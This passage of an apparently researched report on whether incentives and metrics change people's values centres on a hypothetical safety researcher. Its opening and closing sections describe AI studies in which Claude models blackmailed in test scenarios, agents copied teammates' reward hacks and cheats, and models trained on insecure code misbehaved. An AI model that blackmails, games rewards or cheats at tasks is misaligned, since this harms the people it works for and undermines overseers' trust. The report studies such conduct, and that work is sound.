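A token is a word or part of a word, so the advice matched the larger set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Training on the advice also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's conduct, although the AI in these examples never faced a temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

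Anthropic calls that written account a constitution. Training on documents about it, together with stories about AIs behaving well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in another set of tests. In separate training runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

People may be more likely to keep to a standard in a new situation if they understand the reasons for it than if they have only practised following it. Advising others on a dilemma may also prepare people to face their own. Both hypotheses are plausible, but a training run on Claude doesn't establish either of them for humans. Even for Claude, the team doesn't fully understand why some of its methods worked.

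Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't believe these methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking where the rewards encourage it. They taught Claude to behave well in a dilemma, which is different from protecting it against months of being rewarded for doing something else. By analogy, Ruth might be able to explain perfectly why careful reviews matter and still start skimming them.

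The models didn't entirely adopt what they learned, either. After training on the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Similarly, most employees could give different answers when asked what their company's mission is and what they believe themselves.

Other results on whether the effects of training carry over to new situations are mixed. Writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but that the effect tended to vanish after later reasoning training. On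 more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly.

On the other side, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training fixes for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure these faults, which probably made them easier to fix.

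OpenAI's documents had little lasting effect, which is evidence against the simple conclusion that reasons carry over and drills don't. Nobody yet has a good general account of which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure these pressures and observes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

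### Why the resemblance to people is weak evidence

Some of these models behave much like people. They follow the group, carry a bad habit from one task to another, and do better when they have thought about the reasons for a rule. Anders mentions that models sometimes explain their reward hacking as what the user really wanted, and managers hear similar explanations from employees.

We have good reason to expect language models to resemble people in some ways, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers then train them to produce work that people like. The human writing includes millions of accounts of how people act, which a model can draw on when it acts. Vaid points to earlier research in which models reproduced some patterns of human judgement, including conformity.

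The resemblance is hard to use as evidence about people because models learn from human writing. If novels and newspapers usually present small frauds as the start of larger ones, a model could learn that connection and act on it, even if most people who pad an expense claim never do anything worse. We would then learn nothing new about cheats from the experiment, because it would only have reproduced a common belief about them.

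Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that stories have this kind of influence. They suspect that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had read about AIs. In one dilemma, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Training on fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. So the fiction a model has already read could be part of why it misbehaves in such human ways.

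The models also differ too much to stand in for people in general. An accepted cheat led nearly every agent running one OpenAI model to cheat but had no such effect on Claude Opus 5.5, and the experiment doesn't show which of them Ruth is more like. Which company's model is more easily led to cheat also varies between studies. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' hacks far more often than an OpenAI model did.

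An AI result would be better evidence about people if it came from something all learners share, such as the tendency of a reward to strengthen whatever preceded it. Some of the spread from reward hacking to other behavior may have such a cause. But testing people directly would be simpler. Researchers could pay two groups equally for the same shortcut, tell one group it is allowed and the other it is against the rules, and then give everyone an unrelated task on which they could cheat. If breaking the rule is what changes people, the second group should cheat more on that task.

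## What money does to motivation

Since the early 1970s, researchers have run simpler tests of this kind by paying people for things they used to do for free and watching what they did once the payments stopped. Ruth's case raises two questions about money that need different evidence. Her company pays her for particular acts, such as finishing a safety review on time, and that could change how she feels about reviews. Her shares could also make her rich, and wealth might change what she thinks about taxes or inequality no matter how she got it. In both cases, an effect is evidence about her values only if it lasts after the money is gone.

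### How a payment could weaken a motive

Suppose Ruth stays late four hours a week to reread test results, because she thinks they matter. The company then starts paying her for the extra time. Most economic models predict she will stay longer, since she now has two reasons to. Crowding out means a payment or penalty weakens a person's existing wish to do something. If the money adds three hours and the weaker wish takes away two, Ruth stays five hours while the payments last, and her managers think the scheme has worked. When they stop paying her, she stays two. So an incentive can work and crowd out motivation at the same time, and you can detect the crowding out only by removing the incentive.

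Psychologists have several explanations for why the wish might weaken. One is that people like to feel they have chosen what they are doing, and a reward that seems designed to control them reduces that feeling. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025), also describe an explanation in which people infer their motives from their circumstances. On this account, Ruth notices that she gets paid for staying late and concludes that this must be why she does it.

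A payment can also change what an act means. Helping a neighbour move house is a favour, but if the neighbour gives you $10 afterwards, it becomes a badly paid job. Payment can change what other people infer about your motives, too. *Crowding out in blood donation* draws on economic models in which people do good deeds partly to show that they are altruistic. If donors are paid, onlookers can't tell whether they are generous or just want the money.

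These explanations have different implications for Ruth's values. If she goes home on time because staying late no longer impresses anyone, she cares about the test results as much as ever and should start staying late again when the payments end. But if she has come to think of herself as someone who reads test results for money, the change could continue after the payments end.

### Deci's experiments and the dispute over them

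The psychologist Edward Deci studied how rewards affect motivation in two laboratory experiments and one field experiment, reported in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In each, people did an activity over three periods. One group received a reward only in the second period, and a control group never received one. Deci then compared how much each group's motivation had changed between the first and third periods. Money tended to lower motivation, and praise tended to raise it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), which looks back at the experiments, calls them "far from definitive", but the design was good because Deci took the last measurement after the rewards had ended.

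*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 such experiments. A common measure was how long people kept doing the task when they were free to do something else. Rewards for working on the task reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If these times follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means the average person in the rewarded group spent less free time on the task than about 66% of the unrewarded group.

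People's reported interest in the task fell much less, by only 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations when they were rewarded for doing or finishing it. So they may have stopped for a reason other than lost interest. One possibility is contrast, in which a task seems less worthwhile because it paid a minute ago and no longer does. We would expect that effect to fade as people get used to working without the reward.

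Other psychologists doubted that the effect was large enough to matter. Cameron and Pierce pooled the same literature in 1994 and concluded that the harm was limited and easy to avoid. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that this analysis was seriously flawed. Cameron and colleagues published a new analysis the same year, in which rewards for performing well either raised motivation or made no difference. The two camps therefore disagreed even about whether the rewards most like a performance bonus raise or lower motivation.

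The dispute continues, but Bardach and Murayama suggest a sensible way to reconcile much of the evidence. A reward can get people started on something that didn't interest them, and they may then find that they like it. Once they do, a reward is more likely to weaken their interest. They also cite a 2017 study by Goswami and Urminsky in which temporary rewards had a strongly positive net effect on how much people did. If Bardach and Murayama are right, Ruth has more to lose from a bonus for work she already loves than from one for filling in forms.

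On Turner's account, crowding out is compatible with the idea that reward strengthens whatever led to it, even though Ruth would be rewarded for careful reading and do less of it. The effect depends on what she was thinking about when the bonus arrived. If she was thinking about the bonus, the reward strengthens that thought, which gives her no reason to read carefully once the company stops paying.

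### Fining late parents

The best-known example of crowding out involves a penalty. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for anyone more than ten minutes late, and kept it for twelve weeks. More parents came late after the fine began, and lateness did not fall when the researchers removed it.

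*Is a Fine Still a Price?* summarises the usual explanation that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy. Late parents had been imposing on a teacher and probably felt bad about it, but with the fine they became customers paying for a service. The lateness continued after the fine was removed, so the fine seems to have destroyed a scruple that removing it couldn't restore.

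However, the parents may have cared about the teachers as much as before and only learned how the centre would respond to lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini argue that people usually introduce penalties into an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what happens in every case. A parent who didn't know what the centre would do about repeated lateness might have feared losing their child's place. The fine of 10 shekels suggested that the centre would do nothing worse, and parents would still remember this after the fine was removed. We can't tell the two explanations apart from the number of late parents.

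The effect also depends on how people introduce a fine. When a French city began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its municipal day-care centres, lateness fell over the following year. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained that lateness caused trouble for the staff, which should have made it harder to see the fine as a price. But the fine also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents may simply have been responding to heavier penalties.

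### Paying blood donors

The social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would drive altruistic donors away. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) by inviting people in Sweden to become donors. One group was offered nothing, one was offered 50 kronor (about $7), and one could keep the 50 kronor or give it to charity. According to a summary by the consultancy Zviran, 52% of the women agreed without payment, 30% with payment, and 53% when they could give the money away. You would expect this if the women cared about looking generous, to others or to themselves. But payment had no significant effect on the men, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference.

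In larger trials with real donations, rewards have mostly increased giving. A 2013 review by the economist Mario Macis and two colleagues covered 19 rewards that blood services in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina had offered, from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. Eighteen of them raised donations, and in studies that compared rewards of different values, the more valuable ones worked better. The exception was a free cholesterol test, even though it had been among the most popular rewards in surveys. Much of the earlier evidence for crowding out came from asking people what they would do in imaginary situations, and the cholesterol test shows that such answers can be a poor guide to what people actually do.

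*Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) reviewed the experimental evidence and reached a less favourable conclusion. According to *A fair exchange*, it found that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of donating. However, the review had little evidence to pool, and the incentives weren't always financial. Neither review supports Titmuss's prediction that donations would fall.

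*Blood Donations and Incentives* (Goette and Stutzer, 2019) followed more than 10,000 people in the canton of Zurich who had previously given blood without a reward. In the summer of 2006, some of them received a postcard with their usual invitation, promising a lottery ticket worth 5 francs if they donated. The offer raised the donation rate by 5.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 46%. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had often ignored earlier invitations. The most committed donors gave about as often as before, so the ticket didn't put them off. For a question about values, what donors did afterwards matters more.

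Goette and Stutzer then tracked donations for up to 15 months after the offer ended and found no drop, with estimates precise enough to rule out even a small one. However, the blood service insisted on treating everyone at a centre equally, so donors who hadn't been promised a ticket still got one when they turned up. The comparison therefore shows only that knowing about the reward in advance did no lasting harm. Crowding-out theories are mostly about the effect of expecting a reward, but the trial can't rule out an effect of receiving one.

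A drop in blood donations after a reward ends wouldn't by itself prove much about motivation. *Rewarding Altruism?* reports a trial with nearly 100,000 people in which donations fell briefly once the reward was gone. Some donors had rescheduled their donations to collect the reward. Donors also switched to the drives that offered rewards, so a count at one drive can exaggerate the benefit.

Payment for one good cause can also pull effort away from others. *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards* (Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert, 2025) found that an extra coupon worth €1.50 for giving plasma at Belgian Red Cross centres raised plasma donations by 7.1% a month and cut whole-blood donations by 3.3%. The paper's survey suggests that some donors wanted to return the kindness and others took the coupon as a sign that plasma was badly needed. So a payment can also add a good meaning to an act. Blood services seem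 to understand this, as an essay presented in The Faculty Lounge's *New Paper* (2026) surveys thirteen countries and finds that "unpaid" donors nearly always receive something of value.

Of these results, the day-care study gives the clearest sign of an effect that outlasts the incentive, but a change in the parents' beliefs could explain it. Deci's effect also appears after the rewards end, but laboratory experiments rarely follow people for long. The Zurich trial followed people for a long time and found no such effect. If small payments often changed what people care about, we should have clearer evidence of it by now.

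### Getting rich by chance

Rich people tend to be more right-wing than poor people, but this doesn't show that money is the cause, because the two groups also differ in education, family background and much else. Lotteries avoid this problem because the players who become rich are chosen at random.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, tracked British lottery winners and found that those who won larger sums moved to the right. The effect was surprisingly big, as a win of a few thousand pounds seemed to shift people's politics nearly half as much as a good secondary education.

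*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024), a larger Swedish study, found much less. It surveyed 3,362 people between 5 and 22 years after a lottery draw. Most had won something, and the study compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The survey didn't mention lotteries, so it gave winners no reason to think about their prize while answering.

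| Attitude | Change per $100,000 won (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | Yes |
| Placing oneself further to the right | +0.022 | No |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | No |
| Belief that hard work brings success | −0.028 | No |
| Lenient moral views | +0.005 | No |

Winners turned against taxes on wealth, inheritance and property, which Sweden had abolished in the 2000s and politicians sometimes proposed bringing back. The old wealth tax would have cost the winner of a $100,000 prize up to $803 a year. Winners did not turn against redistribution in general or come to believe that successful people deserve their success. If anything, they attributed success more to luck. Winning also made no detectable difference to their answers to moral questions about whether various kinds of behaviour are justifiable.

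Opposition to the taxes also seemed to fade with time. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that it fell from about 0.11 standard deviations per $100,000 just after a win, roughly in step with how much of the prize was left to tax. The trend was not quite statistically significant. If it is real, the winners' values probably never changed and they were protecting their money for as long as they had it, which is close to what Stigler and Becker would have predicted.

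Some of the evidence points to a slightly broader shift. Most of the other political answers moved slightly towards what you would expect from someone who opposes a wealth tax, although each change was too small to distinguish from chance. Large winners, however, became keener on a six-hour working day, usually a left-wing cause, perhaps because many of them had cut their own hours. One of the lotteries belonged to the Swedish Social Democratic Party, and its players leaned left. They also turned against taxes on capital, by 0.099 standard deviations per $100,000 won. Their prior commitment to a left-wing party apparently didn't prevent this, although the group was small and the result was only just significant.

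The moral result is only partly reassuring, because the margin of error allows for a shift towards leniency of about 0.03 standard deviations per $100,000. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a $1 million winner could have shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations, which would be noticeable.

Other experiments seemed to show that merely reminding people of money could change their political attitudes. In 2013 Caruso and colleagues reported that such reminders made people more favourable to free markets and social inequality. FORRT's *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free-market systems and social inequality*, an entry in a database of replications, lists failed replications by two other teams. One team tested four of these effects with large samples and found an average of 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019) pooled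 the wider literature on money reminders and found the largest effects in laboratory studies where people handled money and researchers measured their behaviour. They called for larger, preregistered studies. Until those exist, there is little reason to worry that reminders of money corrupt people's values.

### Does trading make people less moral?

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech offered people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were surplus to other research, and the experimenters gassed or saved them depending on the participants' choices. When people decided on their own, 46% took €10 and let the mouse die. When a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

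The people who decided alone also did so only once, while the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) varied trading and the number of rounds separately in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* Their participants in Zurich could take some of a pot of 20 francs, or leave it and have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected others to disapprove of taking the money.

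| Share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less | Deciding individually | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds, counting each person's lowest price | 69.4% | 74.5% |
| Ten rounds, counting each person's median price | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Within any row, the market makes no significant difference. Having ten rounds lowered people's prices. Falk and Szech in effect compared the top left figure with the 74.5%, which makes markets look corrupting. Bartling and colleagues say that neither experiment is evidence that markets do harm, but that they haven't shown markets to be harmless in general.

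Repetition doesn't seem to have worn down people's values. Average prices were stable over the ten rounds, and they should have fallen if each decision had eroded the participants' scruples. About 40% of the people who decided individually named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who had only one round. The others changed their price between rounds. Going by their lowest prices, 89.5% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, but only 42.1% would going by their highest.

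Bartling and colleagues suggest that people excused behaving badly in one round because they had behaved well in another, or planned to. Only one round, chosen at random, counted, which may have made a lapse easier to excuse. Either way, the worst moment of someone with many chances to do wrong will look worse than that of someone with one chance, even if the two have the same values. Ruth writes dozens of reviews a year, so an outsider who judges her by the most careless of them could wrongly conclude that she has worse values than someone who writes only one.

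### From lottery tickets to pay packages

Large, lasting payments are expensive to study, so researchers have mostly tested small ones. *A fair exchange* objects to drawing conclusions about paying kidney donors from studies of blood donors, because the stakes and the sums are so different. The same caution applies to drawing conclusions about Ruth. The day-care fine and the Swedish payment to blood donors were small enough that people might have cared more about what the fine or payment meant than about the money. Ruth's bonus is half a year's salary, so the money is likely to matter most while it lasts, and there is little evidence about what would happen to her other motives during that time.

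Most crowding-out studies also introduce money where there was none. Ruth has always been paid for her work, so a higher salary doesn't turn a favour into a job. The studies are more relevant to things she does unasked, such as staying late to check a colleague's results or raising a concern about work she isn't responsible for. If a company began paying for each concern raised, it might hear more of them, but people might stop volunteering any once the payments ended.

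The Swedish lotteries come closer in scale. One of them paid some winners between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years, much like a second salary, and their attitudes changed no differently from those of lump-sum winners. But even these sums may be too small. Brännlund and colleagues equate a prize of $100,000 with about $6,000 a year for 20 years. At that rate, a raise of $200,000 a year for the same period would correspond to a prize of about $3.3 million, while the largest lump sum in that lottery was $700,000.

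Prize winners also keep their money if they say the wrong thing, and they don't have to spend their days with people who hope to win the same prize. Ruth would lose her salary, and perhaps some of her shares, if she fell out with the company. She and the company also chose each other. Money that depends on the company's success could also bias her judgement of the risks, even if it doesn't change her values.

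The lottery winners changed their minds about taxes that would have cost them money but kept their broader moral views, and they seemed to change back as the money ran out. If Ruth's shares affect her in the same way, we would expect her to turn against rules that would lower their value, such as a compulsory delay before each release, but keep her views on other companies' safety and on unrelated moral questions. We would also expect her hostility to fade after she sells. If it lasted for years after that, with no new evidence to explain it, the lottery studies would be a poor guide to her case.

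## When measures of success replace the goal

Ruth cares about her standing in the field as well as her salary. Few of the people who judge her have read her work closely, so they go by how many papers she has published, how often other papers cite them, how many people follow her online, and how well her methods score on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. These numbers affect who hires her and who invites her to speak, so they are partly incentives, like her bonus. But she might also start wanting the numbers for their own sake.

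The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this happened to him. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he recalls going into philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status. The top journals mostly published technical work on narrow problems, so he wrote that, and it bored him. Eventually he noticed how odd it was to have given up a lawyer's income for a profession that made sense only if he loved it, and then to write philosophy he hated in order to move up the rankings.

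### Nguyen's account of value capture

Value capture happens when a simplified measure takes over from a person's richer values. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), which uses the term in this sense, gives three conditions. First, the person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the person is in a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of those values. Third, the person takes on that version unmodified, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

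People can use a measure without letting it dominate. Suppose you want to feel less stiff and clumsy after years at a laptop. That goal is hard to act on from day to day, so you buy a step counter and aim for a number. A few months later you ask whether you feel any better, and you keep, change or drop the target accordingly. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. He contrasts it with two friends of a relative who spoiled their long-planned holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

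Responding to an incentive isn't value capture either. In the Tanner Humanities Center's *Scoring systems, games, and value capture*, Nguyen says someone who works for money to support a family hasn't been captured, but someone who comes to care only about the money has. The first person can still ask whether the job is worth it.

Capture doesn't always change how people describe their values. An academic might always say that they value truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Nguyen calls this application capture, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four readings of Ruth. If she comes to measure "preventing accidents" by how many reviews she finishes, she would sincerely tell a friend that she is preventing accidents, and she isn't pretending for a reward. Checking whether she says the same thing in private wouldn't reveal the problem,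 so you would have to ask her how she knows that her work is going well.

Value capture also overlaps only partly with value drift. The forum post *value capture*, which discusses Nguyen's paper, points out that drift can go in any direction, while capture leads to simplified values. Some capture isn't drift in this report's sense. If a person buys a step counter hoping to get hooked, their earlier self approved of the change. A student who adopts a ranking before working out what they want from an education has no earlier value to drift from.

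### Why people adopt simple measures

One reason is that clear goals are pleasant. In a game you know what you are trying to do and how well you have done it, which is rarely true of research. Someone who adopts citations as a goal gets some of that clarity at work. Psychologists have also found that people are more likely to believe a claim that is easy to take in, even if the only difference is a more legible font. Nguyen suggests that people similarly trust numbers more than they should because numbers are familiar.

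Numbers also make it easier to justify yourself to other people. Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that written judgements convey more detail but require shared background, while numbers are easy to understand in other settings because someone has removed the context. A professor's paragraph about a philosophy essay means little to someone in the business school, but everyone knows roughly what an A means. A hiring committee would have to investigate or take Ruth's word for it if she said her paper changed how three teams test their models, but not if she said it had 400 citations. Nguyen has seen groups agree that they care most about something vague, such as fostering curiosity, and then make their daily decisions by whatever metric was available.

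A number can also hide a choice somebody made. In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen recalls a student who argued that fitness is objectively measurable because weight loss is. Scales measure weight objectively, but the student hadn't noticed making a value judgement by treating weight as a measure of health.

Nguyen thinks scoring systems are delightful in games but deadening in institutions because you can stop playing a game, switch to another or change the rules, whereas a student can't opt out of a grade point average. But games may be less separate from life than this implies. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, a reply to Nguyen's earlier work, Camp argues that people's goals are fluid in ordinary life too, which makes both games and life look riskier.

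### What capture costs, and some objections

Nguyen mainly argues that people need to tailor their values to their own lives. He borrows from Elijah Millgram, whose car salesman example appeared earlier, the idea that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing whether life with it is absorbing or dull. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he at first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale. Once he stopped improving, the scale made him miserable, so he began looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and he enjoyed climbing again. A person whose values have been captured stops making such adjustments. An institution can't make them for that person, because it needs a measure that means the same thing everywhere.

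One objection is that everyone gets their values from other people. Nguyen agrees, but says that we normally adapt them. A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in jazz, and she would have been disappointed if his taste had still matched hers exactly ten years later. Another objection is that people often choose to be captured, as many buyers of step counters do. But agreeing to a value doesn't make it fit you any better. Nguyen compares this consent to accepting a software licence, where you take the whole package or nothing.

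Nguyen thinks some institutional measures are better than others, but that the features an institution needs in a measure make it a poor personal goal. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. For a king rewarding his soldiers, hides would be fairer than acres. But only local people could say how big a hide was, which made it useless to a distant administrator. Nguyen's argument is a good reason to expect that no institution's measure will suit everyone, but it doesn't show that a particular person would do badly with one.

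Nguyen doesn't want to abolish metrics. In his interview with Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, he granted that a blunt figure, such as the share of women an employer hires, can expose a bias that nobody wanted to admit. Mounk suggested that prices do better than most metrics, since the same system serves people who want a cheap croissant and people who want an exquisite one. Nguyen partly agreed, but he described his wife's grandparents' house, which had secret passages and an elaborate food garden. The people who bought it to resell removed all of this because few buyers would have paid for it.

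The forum post on value capture raises a harder question. If someone now values their forum score for its own sake, why is it worse for them to pursue it than to write good posts? Nguyen's answer relies mostly on captured people having worse lives, as he did. But he also says that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessperson who lives for money, and his argument is much weaker in such a case. This gap matters less for safety research. If Ruth starts aiming for a high count of reviews when a higher count no longer means better reviews, the people who rely on them could suffer even if she has never been happier.

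### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a measure can make it diverge from the goal. The examples below are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from research |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scorers are partly lucky | A committee hires the most-cited of 200 applicants, whose topic happened to become fashionable |
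| Extremal | A pattern that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones | Among people who publish two to eight papers a year, the busier ones contribute more, but someone who publishes 70 mostly adds their name to other people's work |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure without affecting the goal | Careful labs tend to share their code, so a university orders every lab to share its code, and the labs are no more careful than before |
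| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the measure | Researchers who know that a committee counts citations agree to cite one another |

Only the adversarial kind requires the people being measured to change their behavior. The hiring committee would be misled about its most-cited applicant even if none of the 200 applicants knew about citation counts.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional kind the most fundamental, because no imperfect measure avoids it. A simple model shows how it works. Let $V$ be the true value of a paper and $e$ everything else that affects its score, such as luck and fashion. The score is

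$$U = V + e.$$

Suppose $V$ and $e$ are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_e$, the average true value of papers with a score of $u$ is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,u.$$

With both standard deviations at 1, the fraction is 1/2, so a paper that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. Suppose some researchers start gaming the score, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 2. The fraction falls to 1/5, and the expected value of a paper that scores 3 falls to 0.6. The share of papers scoring 3 or more also rises, from 1.7% to 9.0%.

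Gaming does this damage because some people do more of it than others. If it raised everyone's score by the same amount, readers could subtract that amount.

In this model, gaming makes the measure fail, but the distribution of the papers' true values stays the same. The model doesn't represent what the researchers care about, so it isn't evidence that their values change. A researcher who arranges a few extra citations to keep a job in which she can do important work could have the same score as one who has come to value citations for their own sake.

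### Do people adopt the measures or just comply?

The best-known studies concern the law-school rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying the rankings' effects. Their paper *Rankings and Reactivity* uses "reactivity" to mean the way people change their behaviour because someone is evaluating them. The term covers both compliance, where people do what the measure rewards but their goals stay the same, and adoption, where scoring well on the measure becomes their goal.

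Much of what the schools did looks like compliance. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, the two sociologists interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members and concluded that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank. Nguyen also reads the schools' behavior as a response to incentives. Some schools had distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, but a school that put its mission first would drop in the rankings and quickly lose donations and applicants.

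There is some evidence of a deeper effect. Sauder and Espeland report in *The Discipline of Rankings* that people in law schools tend to internalise the pressure and discipline themselves. Anxiety about the rankings encourages this, and so does resistance to them. But internalising a pressure is not quite the same as adopting a goal. A dean might check every decision against the rankings without being told to, and still be glad if the magazine stopped publishing them.

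Nguyen considers the students a clearer case of capture. Before the rankings, applicants often read about a school's mission, visited, and thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most students' choices. Most seemed to care about rank directly. But employers care about rank too, so an ambitious student has a practical reason to follow the rankings. A student might also believe that rank measures teaching quality, which would be a belief about schools and not a new value. And the earlier and later applicants were different people, so comparing them doesn't show that anyone's values changed. It would help to ask students to choose between two schools with equally good teaching and job prospects but different ranks.

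Incentives were weaker in the case of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who recounts that its creators published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. This looks more like adoption, but a low rank can embarrass a government in front of its voters, which is itself an incentive to raise it.

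The evidence on scientists is also ambiguous. *Thinking with indicators* (Müller and de Rijcke, 2017) draws on three qualitative projects with life scientists in the Netherlands and Austria. The scientists considered how their work would count in publication metrics when they planned projects, organised collaborations and decided when a project was finished. That resembles application capture, because the metrics had become part of how they judged good work. But the scientists needed publications for their careers, so they may have considered the metrics only because they had to.

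*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Psychologists reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports. If the pressure to publish had made them want positive results for their own sake, we would expect them to have kept finding ways to get such results when publication no longer depended on them. The gap is therefore evidence that psychologists were complying with the pressure rather than changing their values. It is not conclusive, because those who choose registered reports may already be more careful than others, or may test riskier ideas.

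Together, these studies show clearly that measures change what people do, and fairly clearly that they affect what people pay attention to. They provide much less evidence about whether people would keep pursuing a measure once the rewards stopped.

### Measures in AI safety research

Safety researchers are judged by the usual academic measures, such as citations, and these probably favour some kinds of safety work over others. Far more people build AI systems than study their risks, so a paper on making models both safer and more useful has a larger audience than one on only making them safer. It will therefore tend to be cited more, even if the other paper does more to prevent accidents.

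Benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. On many of the safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, more capable models reliably did better. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

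Manheim and Garrabrant's framework includes this kind of error, in which a measure depends on both the goal and something else that people have ignored. In the model above, capability would be part of $e$. Suppose Ruth's new training method raises an AI model's truthfulness score by ten points. Before crediting the method, she would need to know how much the score would have risen if she had only made the model more knowledgeable.

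A benchmark that tracks capability can still be useful. A model that knows more medicine and makes fewer medical mistakes is safer for patients who rely on it. But companies would make that improvement anyway, for commercial reasons, so it is poor evidence of what safety research has added.

Some newer tests seem less prone to this problem because they measure what models do when they have a chance to misbehave. In Vaid's experiments, for example, one OpenAI model readily copied teammates' cheats while Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and a difference in general capability seems unlikely to explain that.

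But a safety score can mislead even if it is unrelated to capability. Dubiński and colleagues trained models partly on insecure code, and the models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled the training examples, so they would have passed a benchmark of standard questions.

Choosing a benchmark also involves judging what matters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes this point about capability. The gap between American and Chinese AI might be growing on one metric while it is shrinking on a closely related one, and which metric is right depends on what you think improvements are worth. Similarly, a company that reports how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but not how often the model cheats at its work, has decided which failure is more important, though readers may see only the number and not that decision.

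These problems could get worse as AI takes over more of the research. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the damage depends on how much effort goes into raising the measure, and AI agents can put in a lot of it. Without a test that the agents haven't used, like the one Chen and colleagues kept back, researchers would struggle to tell a real fix from one that only suited the original test.

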